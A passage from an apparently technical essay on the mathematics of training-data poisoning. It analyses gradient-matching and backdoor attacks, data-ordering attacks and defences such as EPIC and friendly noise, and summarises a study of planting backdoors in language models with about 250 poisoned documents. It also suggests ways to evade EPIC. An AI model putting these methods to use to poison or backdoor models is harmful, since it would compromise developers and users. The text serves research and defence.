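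If the poison share is 1% and the clean gradient contributes −0.05, the clean data's weighted contribution against the attacker is $0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0495$, and the poison gradient must contribute more than $0.0495 / 0.01 = 4.95$ to overcome it. Poisons with a gradient of length 10 and an alignment of 0.5 contribute 5, just enough to succeed. Poisons with a gradient of length 5 and an alignment of 0.9 contribute only 4.5 and fail, although they would rank higher under the cosine objective. The requirement falls to 2.45 at a share of 2%, where both sets work, and rises to 49.95 at 0.1%, where both fail.

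The angle still matters for larger steps. In the first set, most of the poisons' gradient points sideways. After weighting by their 1% share, the poisons move the parameters about 0.087 sideways per unit of step size, while the net movement in the useful direction is 0.0005. The curvature penalty in the descent inequality grows with the square of the total movement, so the gain exceeds the penalty only if the step is very short. A perfectly aligned gradient of length 5 would contribute the same 5 in the useful direction with no sideways movement.

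The clean data's contribution also changes during training. In Geiping and colleagues' unpoisoned network, the average alignment turned from positive to negative, so poisons probably need to contribute more as training goes on. Jian and Yang's formula for the required number of poisons is a version of this condition that allows for drift.

### How a poison loses its effect

The length of a poison's gradient depends on how well the model already fits it. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities for the poison and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 at the poison's label and 0 elsewhere. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, with respect to the parameters. The cross-entropy gradient is then

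$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J^\top (p - e_y), \qquad \|\nabla_\theta \ell\| \le \sqrt2\,\|J\|\,(1 - p_y).$$

The bound holds because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$. As the model's probability for the poison's label approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero unless $J$ grows enough to offset this.

In the example above, suppose the poisons' gradient has length 10 when the model gives their label a probability of 0.5. If $J$ and the gradient's direction stay the same, the length falls to 0.2 at a probability of 0.99. The poisons' contribution then drops from 5 to 0.1, far below the required 4.95. The parameter changes they have already caused remain, and the clean samples' gradients also shrink as the model fits them. But if the clean gradients still oppose the adversarial gradient after the model has fitted the poisons, the adversarial loss starts to rise again.

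A 2026 theory of backdoor attacks rests on the same effect. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, consider an attacker who adds a trigger to training samples from one of two classes and flips their labels. The trigger at test time has a fixed strength, but the attacker can choose any strength for the training samples. For linear models, they prove that the model's response to the trigger peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. With a very strong trigger, the model separates the poisons so easily that the loss provides almost no gradient in the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, the learned weight on the trigger is approximately

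$$\frac{A\,a}{B + C\,a^2},$$

where $a$ is the training strength and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. The peak is at $a = \sqrt{B/C}$.

The weight declines because a stronger trigger needs less weight to change the output by the same amount. Suppose the model fits the poisons once the trigger adds 4 to its output. A trigger of strength 1 then needs a weight of 4, while a trigger of strength 8 needs a weight of 0.5. A test trigger of strength 0.5 adds 2 to the output of the model trained on the weaker trigger and 0.25 to the output of the model trained on the stronger one.

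Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack also worked best when the trigger pointed in a direction in which the clean data vary little. Clean samples counteract the poisons only weakly there, which corresponds to a small opposing term in the mixture condition. Their attacker flips labels and uses a trigger, so the theory supports the claim that fitted poisons fade but does not give the best size for a clean-label perturbation.

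### Matching length as well as direction

Clean-label poisons start with shorter gradients than mislabelled ones. A trained surrogate already classifies an unaltered Labrador photograph correctly, so the photograph's gradient is short, while the gradient for an otter labelled "Labrador" is long. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* therefore argues that the attacker should also control the length of the poisons' gradient, which may otherwise be too short to counteract the clean data.

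One way to do so is to minimise the squared distance between the two gradients:

$$\|g_{\text{adv}} - g_{\text{poi}}\|^2 = \|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2 - 2\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{poi}}\rangle + \|g_{\text{poi}}\|^2.$$

When the poisons' gradient is much shorter than the adversarial gradient, the last term is negligible, so lowering the distance is nearly the same as raising the inner product, which the mixture condition requires. At a fixed angle, though, the distance is smallest when $\|g_{\text{poi}}\| = \|g_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma_{\text{poi}}$. The objective penalises growth beyond that length, even if the poisons are still too weak to outweigh the clean data.

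The paper's preferred objective multiplies the squared distance by one minus the cosine. The targets in its main experiment were cars, each photographed about 100 times from all sides. The attacker received ten photographs of a car, and the researchers measured success on the rest. The surrogate and victim models had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the poison share was 1% and the pixel limit was 16. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the share was 0.5% and the limit was 8.

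| Objective | Small ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 30.4% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 67.0% | 48.4% |
| Distance | 75.4% | 77.3% | 87.3% | 68.1% | 16.5% |
| Product of both | 76.5% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 81.9% | 56.2% |

The product beats the cosine by an average of 19.5 percentage points across the four CIFAR-10 networks. More than half of that gain comes from the small ConvNet, without which the average is 10.6 points. This fits Geiping and colleagues' earlier finding that the distance objective did better on very thin networks.

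Distance alone did much worse than the cosine, which compares only direction, on the ImageNet subset and on the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where each target is a single known photograph. With one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, average success on that benchmark across three victim architectures was 29.7% for the cosine, 18.7% for the distance and 38.0% for the product. The experiments show that gradient length matters, but they did not measure the clean data's contribution, so they cannot confirm that longer gradients helped by outweighing it.

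The success rates on unseen photographs are notable because poisons made for a single photograph often fail on even a slightly different one. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with *feature collision*, which makes the poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features, and *Convex Polytope*, which surrounds the target with poisons in that feature space. When they mirrored the target, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of Convex Polytope fell from 88% to 40%. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* similarly found that poisons optimised with the cosine objective for one view of a car worked mainly on views close to it.

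With ten views of the target, the attacker matches the poisons' gradient to the average adversarial gradient $\bar g$ of those views. To first order, the poisons' part of a training step also lowers the adversarial loss on a new view if that view's gradient differs from $\bar g$ by less than $\|\bar g\|\cos\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the angle between $\bar g$ and the poisons' gradient. Longer poison gradients then lower the loss further on all such views. The attack also worked on household objects under different backgrounds and lighting, with 54.9% success on unseen photographs. Randomly cropping and flipping the known photographs of the target while making the poisons lowered success, so these transformations are a poor substitute for photographs from new angles.

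### Gradients that no allowed image has

An attacker may know what gradient the poisons need to produce and still find no image that produces it. In some forms of distributed training, participants send gradients instead of data, and a malicious participant can send any vector. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares this attacker with one who can only supply samples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so even 500 poisons, with 1.5 million pixel values between them, can produce only a small part of all possible gradients.

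When a privacy attack reconstructs a training image from its gradient, a matching image must exist because a real image produced the gradient. If an attacker makes up a gradient, there may be no image that matches it. The adversarial gradient in targeted poisoning lies between these cases. The target with the adversarial label produces this gradient, but the clean-label threat model excludes that sample and everything close to it.

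An exact match isn't necessary, since the poisons only have to contribute enough along one direction. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, imperfectly matched poisons reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing with as few as 1% of the samples poisoned, although sending gradients directly was more effective overall. The attacker saw the victim's current parameters and computed new poisons at every training step. The attacker also aimed to ruin accuracy in general and did not have to keep the poisons close to real photographs, so the result doesn't show how much a tight pixel limit would weaken the attack.

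Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched 500 CIFAR-10 poisons made by gradient matching for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of them, about 40 images. A different attack, on a victim who trained only the last layer, needed around 90% of its poisons. Yang et al. attribute the difference to the number of gradient entries that a poison has to match, which is much smaller for one layer.

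If only 40 poisons in a training set of 50,000 images help the attacker and the other poisons are neutral, the effective poison share is 0.08% instead of 1%. If clean images contribute −0.05 each on average, those 40 poisons would have to contribute more than 62 each on average to outweigh them.

### Cancelling the clean gradient at the end of training

The mixture condition concerns one step. If training converges, the full gradient is zero, so at the final parameters

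$$q\,g_{\text{poi}} + (1-q)\,g_{\text{clean}} = 0.$$

The poisons' gradient must then point in the opposite direction to the clean gradient and be $(1-q)/q$ times as long, which is 99 times when poisons make up 1% of the training data. Its angle to the adversarial gradient no longer matters. Gradient Cancelling, the earlier attack that Engstrom and colleagues outperformed, searches for poisons that meet this condition at parameters the attacker has chosen.

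Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which parameters any set of poisons could reach in this way. For logistic regression, the answer follows from the fading of fitted samples. Let $t$ be a sample's margin, the inner product of the parameters $\theta$ and the input, with a sign that makes it positive when the model is right. The inner product of $\theta$ with the sample's gradient is

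$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

This quantity has a minimum of about −0.28, at a margin of about 1.28. The quantity is closer to zero at smaller positive margins because the input has only a small component along $\theta$, and at larger margins because the model fits the sample so well that the sample's gradient is small.

Now let $a$ be the inner product of $\theta$ with the clean gradient. If $a$ is positive, the clean data push the model away from $\theta$, and the poisons can hold it there only if

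$$\frac{\text{number of poisons}}{\text{number of clean samples}} \ge \frac{a}{0.28}.$$

For $a = 0.03$, the attacker needs about 11 poisons per 100 clean samples, however extreme the poisons are. Linear regression with a squared loss has no such threshold, because a sample's error, and so its gradient, can grow without limit. For neural networks, meeting a similar threshold for the last layer is necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients of the other layers must also cancel.

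In a test on a small two-dimensional dataset, the attack lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% once the number of poisons reached the threshold. A deep network can become much less accurate even with too few poisons to reach the attacker's chosen parameters. Lu and colleagues chose ResNet-18 parameters that would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points, and estimated that reaching them would take 1.29 poisons per clean image. With only 3 poisons per 100 clean images, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and an adapted form of gradient matching lowered it by 6.0.

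With many different parameter vectors, the model labels the same otter photograph "Labrador", and the attacker needs the victim to reach only one of them. A high threshold for one vector is therefore not the minimum poison share needed to attack a single target.

The calculation also allows any input, including images with impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisons for a logistic regression on handwritten digits to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy at 10 poisons per 100 clean images shrank from 63.8 to 26.8 points.

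### Poison share or number of poisons

Researchers usually report an attacker's budget as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this is enough to describe an attack. They kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while a clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. The share alone therefore does not determine success. But the number of poisons and the amount of clean data grew together, so the test does not show which of them mattered.

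A rough calculation separates the two. With batches of $B$ samples, one pass through the data takes $N/B$ steps. If the gradients hardly changed during the pass, the summed contributions, multiplied by the step size, would be

$$\text{poisons: } \frac{\alpha P}{B}\,\langle u, g_{\text{poi}}\rangle, \qquad \text{clean data: } \frac{\alpha (N-P)}{B}\,\langle u, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle.$$

The first expression does not depend on the size of the training set, because adding clean data makes the poisons a smaller part of each step but also adds steps. Only the number of poisons matters if the clean data's contribution is near zero. If training on the clean data counteracts the poisons, the total effect grows with the size of the training set, so the poisons' share of the data matters again.

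Backdoors in language models come close to the neutral case. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The poisons were documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 in every model size, though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

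Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. The number of poisons was also the main factor when they mixed poisons with 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples and fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger.

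When a trigger phrase never occurs in the clean data, training on those data does little to counteract the backdoor. It did have some effect in another experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. A single target image is different, because a larger training set will normally contain more correctly labelled otters that resemble it. The finding that 250 poisons suffice should therefore not be extended to targeted attacks on individual images.

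Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisons in total when each batch contained more of them, which does not fit the simple sum. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. An optimiser that limits the length of each step, for instance by clipping gradients, would produce the same pattern.

### Two defences that use the poisons' gradients

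If a few poisons with unusual gradients cause the misclassification, removing them should stop the attack. Yang and colleagues' defence, *EPIC*, does this during training. Within each class, it selects representative samples, assigns every other sample to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative that has no other samples assigned to it. Filters that drop the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean data than *EPIC* and missed many effective poisons.

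Effective poisons can have gradients that look isolated from one another, even though gradient matching pulls them all in one direction, because the space has millions of dimensions. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.3 with the adversarial gradient, and that their remaining components are at right angles to one another. Any two of the gradients then have a cosine of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so each looks isolated. The remaining components mostly cancel in the average, whose cosine with the adversarial gradient is 0.89. But averaging does not increase the component along the adversarial gradient, which is still 0.3 times the length of a single gradient. This is another reason why a high cosine can accompany a weak attack.

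Yang and colleagues observed this isolation after a few epochs, before the attack took effect. They report that EPIC made gradient matching ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy, and that it ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* later tested EPIC against the attack with the product objective. About 20% of the target images were still misclassified, compared with 90% without a defence. That attack was not designed to evade EPIC. An attacker who wanted to evade it could try to give each poison a neighbour with a similar gradient, though this would probably reduce alignment somewhat.

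The same three researchers, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), proposed a second defence in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that leaves the poisons in the training set and disturbs them. They observe that a small perturbation can turn an image's gradient towards the adversarial gradient only where the loss changes sharply, so effective poisons sit on small peaks of the training loss. This agrees with the cross-entropy formula, since a correctly labelled image that the model fits well has a small gradient. Moving a poison slightly off its peak should stop its gradient from matching the adversarial gradient.

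The defence adds two kinds of noise to every training image. After about five epochs, the victim computes the largest perturbation of each image that barely changes the model's prediction, and keeps this "friendly" noise fixed. The victim also adds a little new random noise at every later iteration. Liu and colleagues report that the combination made gradient matching and several other attacks ineffective while lowering accuracy only slightly.

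Liu and colleagues also argue that an adaptive attacker can't break the defence, because the attacker could anticipate the friendly noise but would face far too many possible combinations of random noise. The number of combinations is a weak argument on its own, since the attacker doesn't need to try them all. Geiping and colleagues' attacker faced the same problem with random crops and flips and largely overcame it by averaging over them, though averaging may be harder with random pixel noise, which varies in many more ways. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small random noise alone failed to stop attacks, so their defence depends heavily on the friendly noise, which an attacker can anticipate.

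Other ways of changing the pixels give mixed support to the idea that the match is fragile. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, JPEG compression of the training images cut attack success from 90.1% to 0.1%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 83.6%. Storing the pixel values with fewer bits cut success to 2.5% and accuracy to 89.3%. Gaussian blur had almost no effect, leaving attack success at 90.0%. Some perturbations evidently survive changes that average neighbouring pixels, so a poison's fragility depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

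## What changes under mini-batch SGD, momentum and Adam

The mixture condition and Proposition 1 both assume that the victim computes the gradient over the whole training set before every step. Victims who train deep networks almost never do this and instead use a small batch at each step, usually with momentum or Adam. Each choice changes the direction or length of the step, so the inner product between the adversarial gradient and the full training gradient no longer determines whether the step lowers the adversarial loss.

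### Descent on average

Suppose the victim draws $B$ samples at random for each step. The batch gradient then equals the full training gradient on average, but any single batch can be far from it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance between one sample's gradient and the full gradient. The squared length of the batch gradient is then $\|g_{\text{tr}}\|^2 + \sigma^2/B$ on average. Averaging the descent inequality over all possible batches gives

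$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta')\big] \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{tr}}\rangle + \frac{M\alpha^2}{2}\Big(\|g_{\text{tr}}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\Big).$$

Mini-batch noise averages to zero, so the gain in the middle term is the same as for full gradient descent. Its only effect is to increase the curvature penalty, which means the victim must take smaller steps for the adversarial loss to fall. In the earlier two-parameter example, with training gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ and adversarial gradient $(1, 0)$, any step size below 1.2 reduced the adversarial loss. If $\sigma^2/B = 4$, the limit drops to 0.24.

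Mini-batch noise matters more as training goes on, because the full gradient shrinks near a minimum of the training loss while the gradients of single samples may stay large and cancel only on average. At a constant step size, the penalty can then exceed the gain. Victims usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the penalty faster than the gain. If the network fits every sample, the single-sample gradients vanish too, which removes the problem.

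An inequality about averages can also hold even when many individual steps are harmful. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark for training from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 images are poisons and each batch holds 128 images, so about 28% of batches ($0.99^{128}$) contain no poison. If only 0.1% of the images were poisons, about 88% of batches would contain none.

In the marginal case from the previous section, each poison contributes 5 along the adversarial gradient and each clean sample contributes −0.05, so at a poison share of 1% these contributions average to just 0.0005 in the full gradient.

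| Poisons in the batch | Probability | Contribution of the batch gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% | −0.050 |
| 1 | 35.7% | −0.011 |
| 2 | 22.9% | +0.029 |
| 3 or more | 13.8% | +0.068 or more |

To first order, the average step lowers the adversarial loss, but 63% of steps raise it. The standard deviation across batches is 0.044, almost 90 times the average. If the victim draws every batch independently, the accumulated gain exceeds one standard deviation of the accumulated noise only after about 7,900 steps, or 20 epochs.

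Most training routines instead shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch, so every epoch includes all 500 poisons. To first order, the random differences between batches cancel by the end of the epoch. The epoch is therefore a better unit than the step for judging whether a victim's training favours the attacker.

### Momentum and weight decay

With momentum, each step follows a weighted sum of past batch gradients. The weights $1, \mu, \mu^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\mu)$, which is 10 for the usual $\mu = 0.9$. If the gradient hardly changes, the steps are therefore about ten times as long as those of plain SGD at the same learning rate, and the limit on the learning rate is about ten times lower.

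Momentum also spreads each poison's effect over time. Seven steps after its batch, a poison's gradient still has nearly half its original weight, so even a step on a batch without poisons usually includes poison gradients from earlier batches. If poisons make up 1% of the data, the probability of ten batches in a row without any is below one in 300,000. Momentum reduces the noise in each step relative to the average direction, although every batch eventually moves the parameters by its full amount.

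Momentum can also make a step follow out-of-date gradients. Suppose a model has one parameter, the adversarial gradient is 1 and the current training gradient is 0.5, so the two are perfectly aligned. If the weighted sum of the earlier gradients was −1 and the momentum coefficient is 0.9, the new sum is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.5 = -0.4$. The parameter moves the wrong way and the adversarial loss rises. A proof for momentum therefore has to use the inner product of the adversarial gradient with the whole sum, not with the current training gradient.

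With momentum, the poisons in the earlier quadratic example still help the attacker at first and then hurt. The model reaches the same end point, but sooner. At a step size of 0.005 and $\mu = 0.9$, the largest early reduction in the adversarial loss is about $0.0095w$, compared with $0.005w$ without momentum, where $w$ is the weight of the poisons. After four steps, the loss is above its starting value again. By step 100 it has risen by $0.98w$, compared with $0.37w$ without momentum.

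Weight decay changes the parameters that training converges to. It adds $\omega\theta$ to the training gradient, where $\omega$ is a small constant, and so pulls all parameters towards zero. In logistic regression, this shrinks the target's logit towards zero and moves the probability of "Labrador" towards one half. This helps the attacker while the model still labels the target "otter", but it cannot raise the probability above one half. Once the attack has succeeded, weight decay lowers that probability and so works against the attacker.

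In the quadratic setting, weight decay also adds $\omega$ to every curvature, which limits how far a poison can push the model in a flat direction. Schwarzschild and colleagues used $\omega = 0.0002$, which has almost no effect except in directions with curvatures around 0.0002 or less. Preventing the reversal in the quadratic example would take an $\omega$ above 98.

### An attacker who controls the order of the data

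All of this relies on the victim choosing batches at random. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) considers an attacker who controls only which samples reach the model and when, without changing any images or labels. Such an attacker might have compromised the storage system or the software that loads the data.

To see what order can do, let $L_j$ be the loss on the $j$-th batch of an epoch with $n$ batches. Expanding the epoch around its starting parameters $\theta_0$ gives

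$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta_0 - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla L_j(\theta_0) + \alpha^2 \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_0)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_0).$$

Unlike the first sum, the second depends on the order of the batches, because each batch's gradient is computed after the earlier batches have moved the parameters. Suppose one batch has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and another $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, and training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the full gradient is zero, with a step size of 0.1. If the first batch comes first, the parameter ends at −0.01, and if it comes second, at +0.01. In both cases it ends slightly closer to the later batch's minimum. The order alone therefore determines whether an adversarial loss that decreases as $\theta$ increases goes up or down.

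An effect of size $\alpha^2$ can add up over an epoch. Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam and ordered the data by its loss on a second, smaller network that they trained at the same time. Changing the order of whole batches lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to 78–80%. Regrouping individual images into different batches lowered it to 26–31%, although each image still appeared once per epoch. Batch normalisation may explain part of the second drop, since sorting images by loss also changes the statistics within each batch. On a text-classification task, reordering whole batches had almost no effect.

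Their second attack is closer to targeted poisoning. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisons would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with nearly the same gradient. For example, let four clean samples have gradients $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let the adversarial gradient be $(1,1)$. The full training gradient is zero, but a batch of the first and third samples has the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$, which points in the same direction as the adversarial gradient. A victim who sees every sample once per epoch would later train on the second and fourth samples, which would undo most of the effect, but this attacker can repeat some samples and leave others out.

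Shumailov and colleagues used the method to plant a backdoor in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had access to the victim's model, the trigger worked 91% of the time (±13 points), compared with 99% for an ordinary backdoor with altered images. When the attacker had no access, it worked 68% of the time (±19 points).

This is a hard case for the gradient alignment argument. The training set is clean, so at any given parameters the full training gradient is the same as it would be without an attacker, and measuring its alignment would not reveal the attack. But the model's updates follow the average gradient of the batches it actually receives. The attacker in the *Witches' Brew* threat model cannot choose those batches, so random sampling prevents this problem there. Random sampling is still an assumption, one that was not needed for Proposition 1 because full gradient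 descent has no batches.

### Adam follows a rescaled gradient

Adam changes the direction of the step even when the victim uses the full gradient. Write its step as $\theta' = \theta - \alpha d$, where $d = \hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v} + \tau)$ is the average gradient after Adam's rescaling. The descent inequality becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta') \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}}, d\rangle + \frac{M\alpha^2}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

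The adversarial gradient must therefore have a positive inner product with $d$. A positive inner product with $g_{\text{tr}}$ is not enough.

At Adam's first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so each entry of $d$ is almost exactly +1 or −1. Suppose the training gradient is $(10, 1, 1)$ and the adversarial gradient is $(1, -2, -2)$. Their inner product is $10 - 2 - 2 = 6$, so a small step of gradient descent lowers the adversarial loss by about $6\alpha$. Adam's first step uses $d = (1, 1, 1)$, whose inner product with the adversarial gradient is $1 - 2 - 2 = -3$, so a small step raises the adversarial loss by about $3\alpha$.

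The large first entry dominated the plain inner product, but Adam gives it no more weight than the other two. Reversing the sign of the adversarial gradient reverses both results, and Adam then helps the attacker where gradient descent would not. The example shows that the optimiser can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that Adam is safer or more dangerous in general.

If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, dividing each entry by a positive number cannot make their inner product negative. Otherwise, the bound from the section on training runs applies, with $r$ now the ratio of the largest to the smallest rescaling factor. The inner product is guaranteed to stay positive if the alignment exceeds $(r-1)/(r+1)$. In the example, $r$ is 10, so the threshold is 0.82, but the alignment is 0.20. In a real network, some entries of the gradient are close to zero, which makes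 $r$ large and pushes the threshold towards 1.

Adam also changes the length of the step. Its first step has length $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ parameters, whatever the size of the gradient. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and Kingma and Ba's suggested $\alpha = 0.001$, that is about 3.3. Proposition 1 would still fail with longer steps in the earlier counterexample, where the victim's optimum is at $\theta = 1$ and the attacker's is at 2. The training gradient changes sign at 1, so the parameter turns back before it reaches 2.

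### Rescaling and the end of training

Adam rescales the gradient differently at each step, but a fixed rescaling is easier to analyse and shows what an optimiser can and can't change. In their theory of poisoned pre-training, Halder and colleagues have the optimiser multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix $S$. The filter that determines which directions the model has had time to learn then depends on the curvatures of the rescaled loss.

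In the same model, the first step changes the adversarial loss by $-\alpha w\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top S\, g_{\text{poi}}$, which depends on the fixed rescaling $S$. Training still stops where the training gradient is zero, and with a single minimum, that point does not depend on $S$. The change at convergence is therefore $-w\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{poi}}$, as before.

In the quadratic example, the first step of plain gradient descent lowers the adversarial loss by $\alpha w$. If each entry of the poisons' gradient $(-1, 2)$ were divided by its curvature (1 and 100 respectively), the first step would instead raise the adversarial loss by $0.98\alpha w$, so the harm would be visible from the start. Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount in opposite directions, which leaves the adversarial loss unchanged.

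Deep networks have many minima, so the optimiser may also affect which one the victim reaches. The theory does not cover this, and the accompanying experiments measure loss on clean text rather than on a single chosen target.

### How poisons change Adam's scale

Adam's scale is not fixed, because the poisons' own gradients enter the running average of squares. A rough calculation for one parameter shows the effect. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the batches contains a poison that adds $s$ to this parameter's gradient, and the clean gradient varies around zero with mean square $c^2$. Once both running averages have settled, the average step per unit of learning rate is about

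$$\frac{p\,s}{\sqrt{p\,s^2 + c^2}},$$

compared with $p\,s$ for SGD.

With batches of 128, about four poisons in a training set of 50,000 give $p = 0.01$. If the clean data don't affect the parameter, so that $c = 0$, the result is $\sqrt p = 0.1$, whatever the size of $s$. A rare signal therefore has more influence than its frequency suggests on a parameter that little else affects.

If the clean data do use the parameter, longer poison gradients help at first and then stop helping. With $c = 1$:

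| Size of the poison's gradient, $s$ | Average step, SGD | Average step, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.100 |

Raising $s$ from 10 to 100 multiplies the effect by 10 under SGD but only by 1.4 under Adam, because the poison also raises the number that Adam divides by. The larger divisor then shortens the steps that clean data cause in the same parameter. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, squared gradients lose their weight over roughly a thousand steps, so the steps can stay shorter for more than two epochs on CIFAR-10.

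Under Adam, a poison's effect on each parameter depends on the size of its gradient relative to the usual gradient for that parameter. The calculation assumes that Adam's scaling has settled and that the parameters are independent, so it describes a tendency and cannot predict a success rate.

### What the comparisons of optimisers show

Schwarzschild and colleagues report that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their appendix supports this less clearly than their main text does. The appendix gives the following success rates, each from 100 trials, for two targeted attacks (feature collision and Convex Polytope) and two backdoor attacks.

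| Attack | Original setting | Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | Normalisation and augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | not tested | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | not tested | 11% |

Most of the fall in the first two rows occurs with Adam still in place, so the change of optimiser cannot explain it. The backdoor rows also suggest a cause other than the optimiser, because the original versions of those attacks already used SGD and their success collapsed when the researchers changed how they prepared the images. This fits the earlier finding that random crops and flips disrupt finely tuned perturbations.

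With image preparation held equal, switching from Adam to SGD affected the two targeted attacks differently. Feature collision did slightly better against SGD, by 9 points with a standard error of about 7, which could be chance. Convex Polytope did much worse, dropping 25 points, from 37% to 12%, with a standard error of about 6. The main text gives 19.09% for Convex Polytope under SGD, without explaining the discrepancy. The appendix lists only SGD among its training set-ups for ResNet-18, the network in the Convex Polytope test, so it doesn't document the Adam-trained models used for the 37% result.

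A more basic problem is that these numbers may not compare optimisers on poisoned data. According to the appendix, the optimiser was changed in *pre-training*, when the network learns from clean data. The victim is trained on the poisons later, during fine-tuning, which used Adam for both attacks in the original settings. Nothing in the appendix indicates a switch at that stage, so both victims may have been trained on the poisons with the same optimiser. In that case, the comparison is about which kind of pretrained network is easier to poison.

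The pretrained networks also differed in accuracy. In the feature-collision test, the network trained with Adam classified 90.4% of its training images and 82.4% of the test images correctly, while the one trained with SGD reached 98.8% and 85.9%. Any difference in attack success could come from how well each network had learned the task.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) compares optimisers for the stage that trains on the poisoned samples, in which the attacker fine-tunes a large "teacher" network to plant a backdoor. The victim then trains a smaller "student" to imitate the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on students in 97% to 99% of cases when the teacher was fine-tuned with SGD, and in 94% to 98% with Adam. On 50 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher with Adam. Wang and Zhao conclude that the optimiser has only a minor influence.

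They reached that result by giving Adam a learning rate a hundred times smaller, to keep the effective steps comparable. When they raised SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, success on one kind of student fell from 97.4% to 3.6%. A comparison of optimisers with poorly matched learning rates could therefore reflect the learning rates more than the optimisers. In this attack, though, the attacker runs and tunes the optimiser, whereas in targeted poisoning the victim does.

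A third comparison involves attacks on overall accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues added simple repeating patterns to every training image so that a network would learn the patterns instead of the objects (*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, 2022). They trained ResNet-18s with SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam, each under three learning-rate schedules. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 12.2% over the nine combinations, with a spread of 1.2 points. For perturbations made of random noise, the average was 33.4% and the spread was 31.2 points.

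The training settings barely affected one attack but strongly affected another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published only the averages, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from the optimiser and how much from the schedule. All of the data was also poisoned, so there was no balance between clean and poisoned samples, which is what decides whether a targeted attack succeeds.

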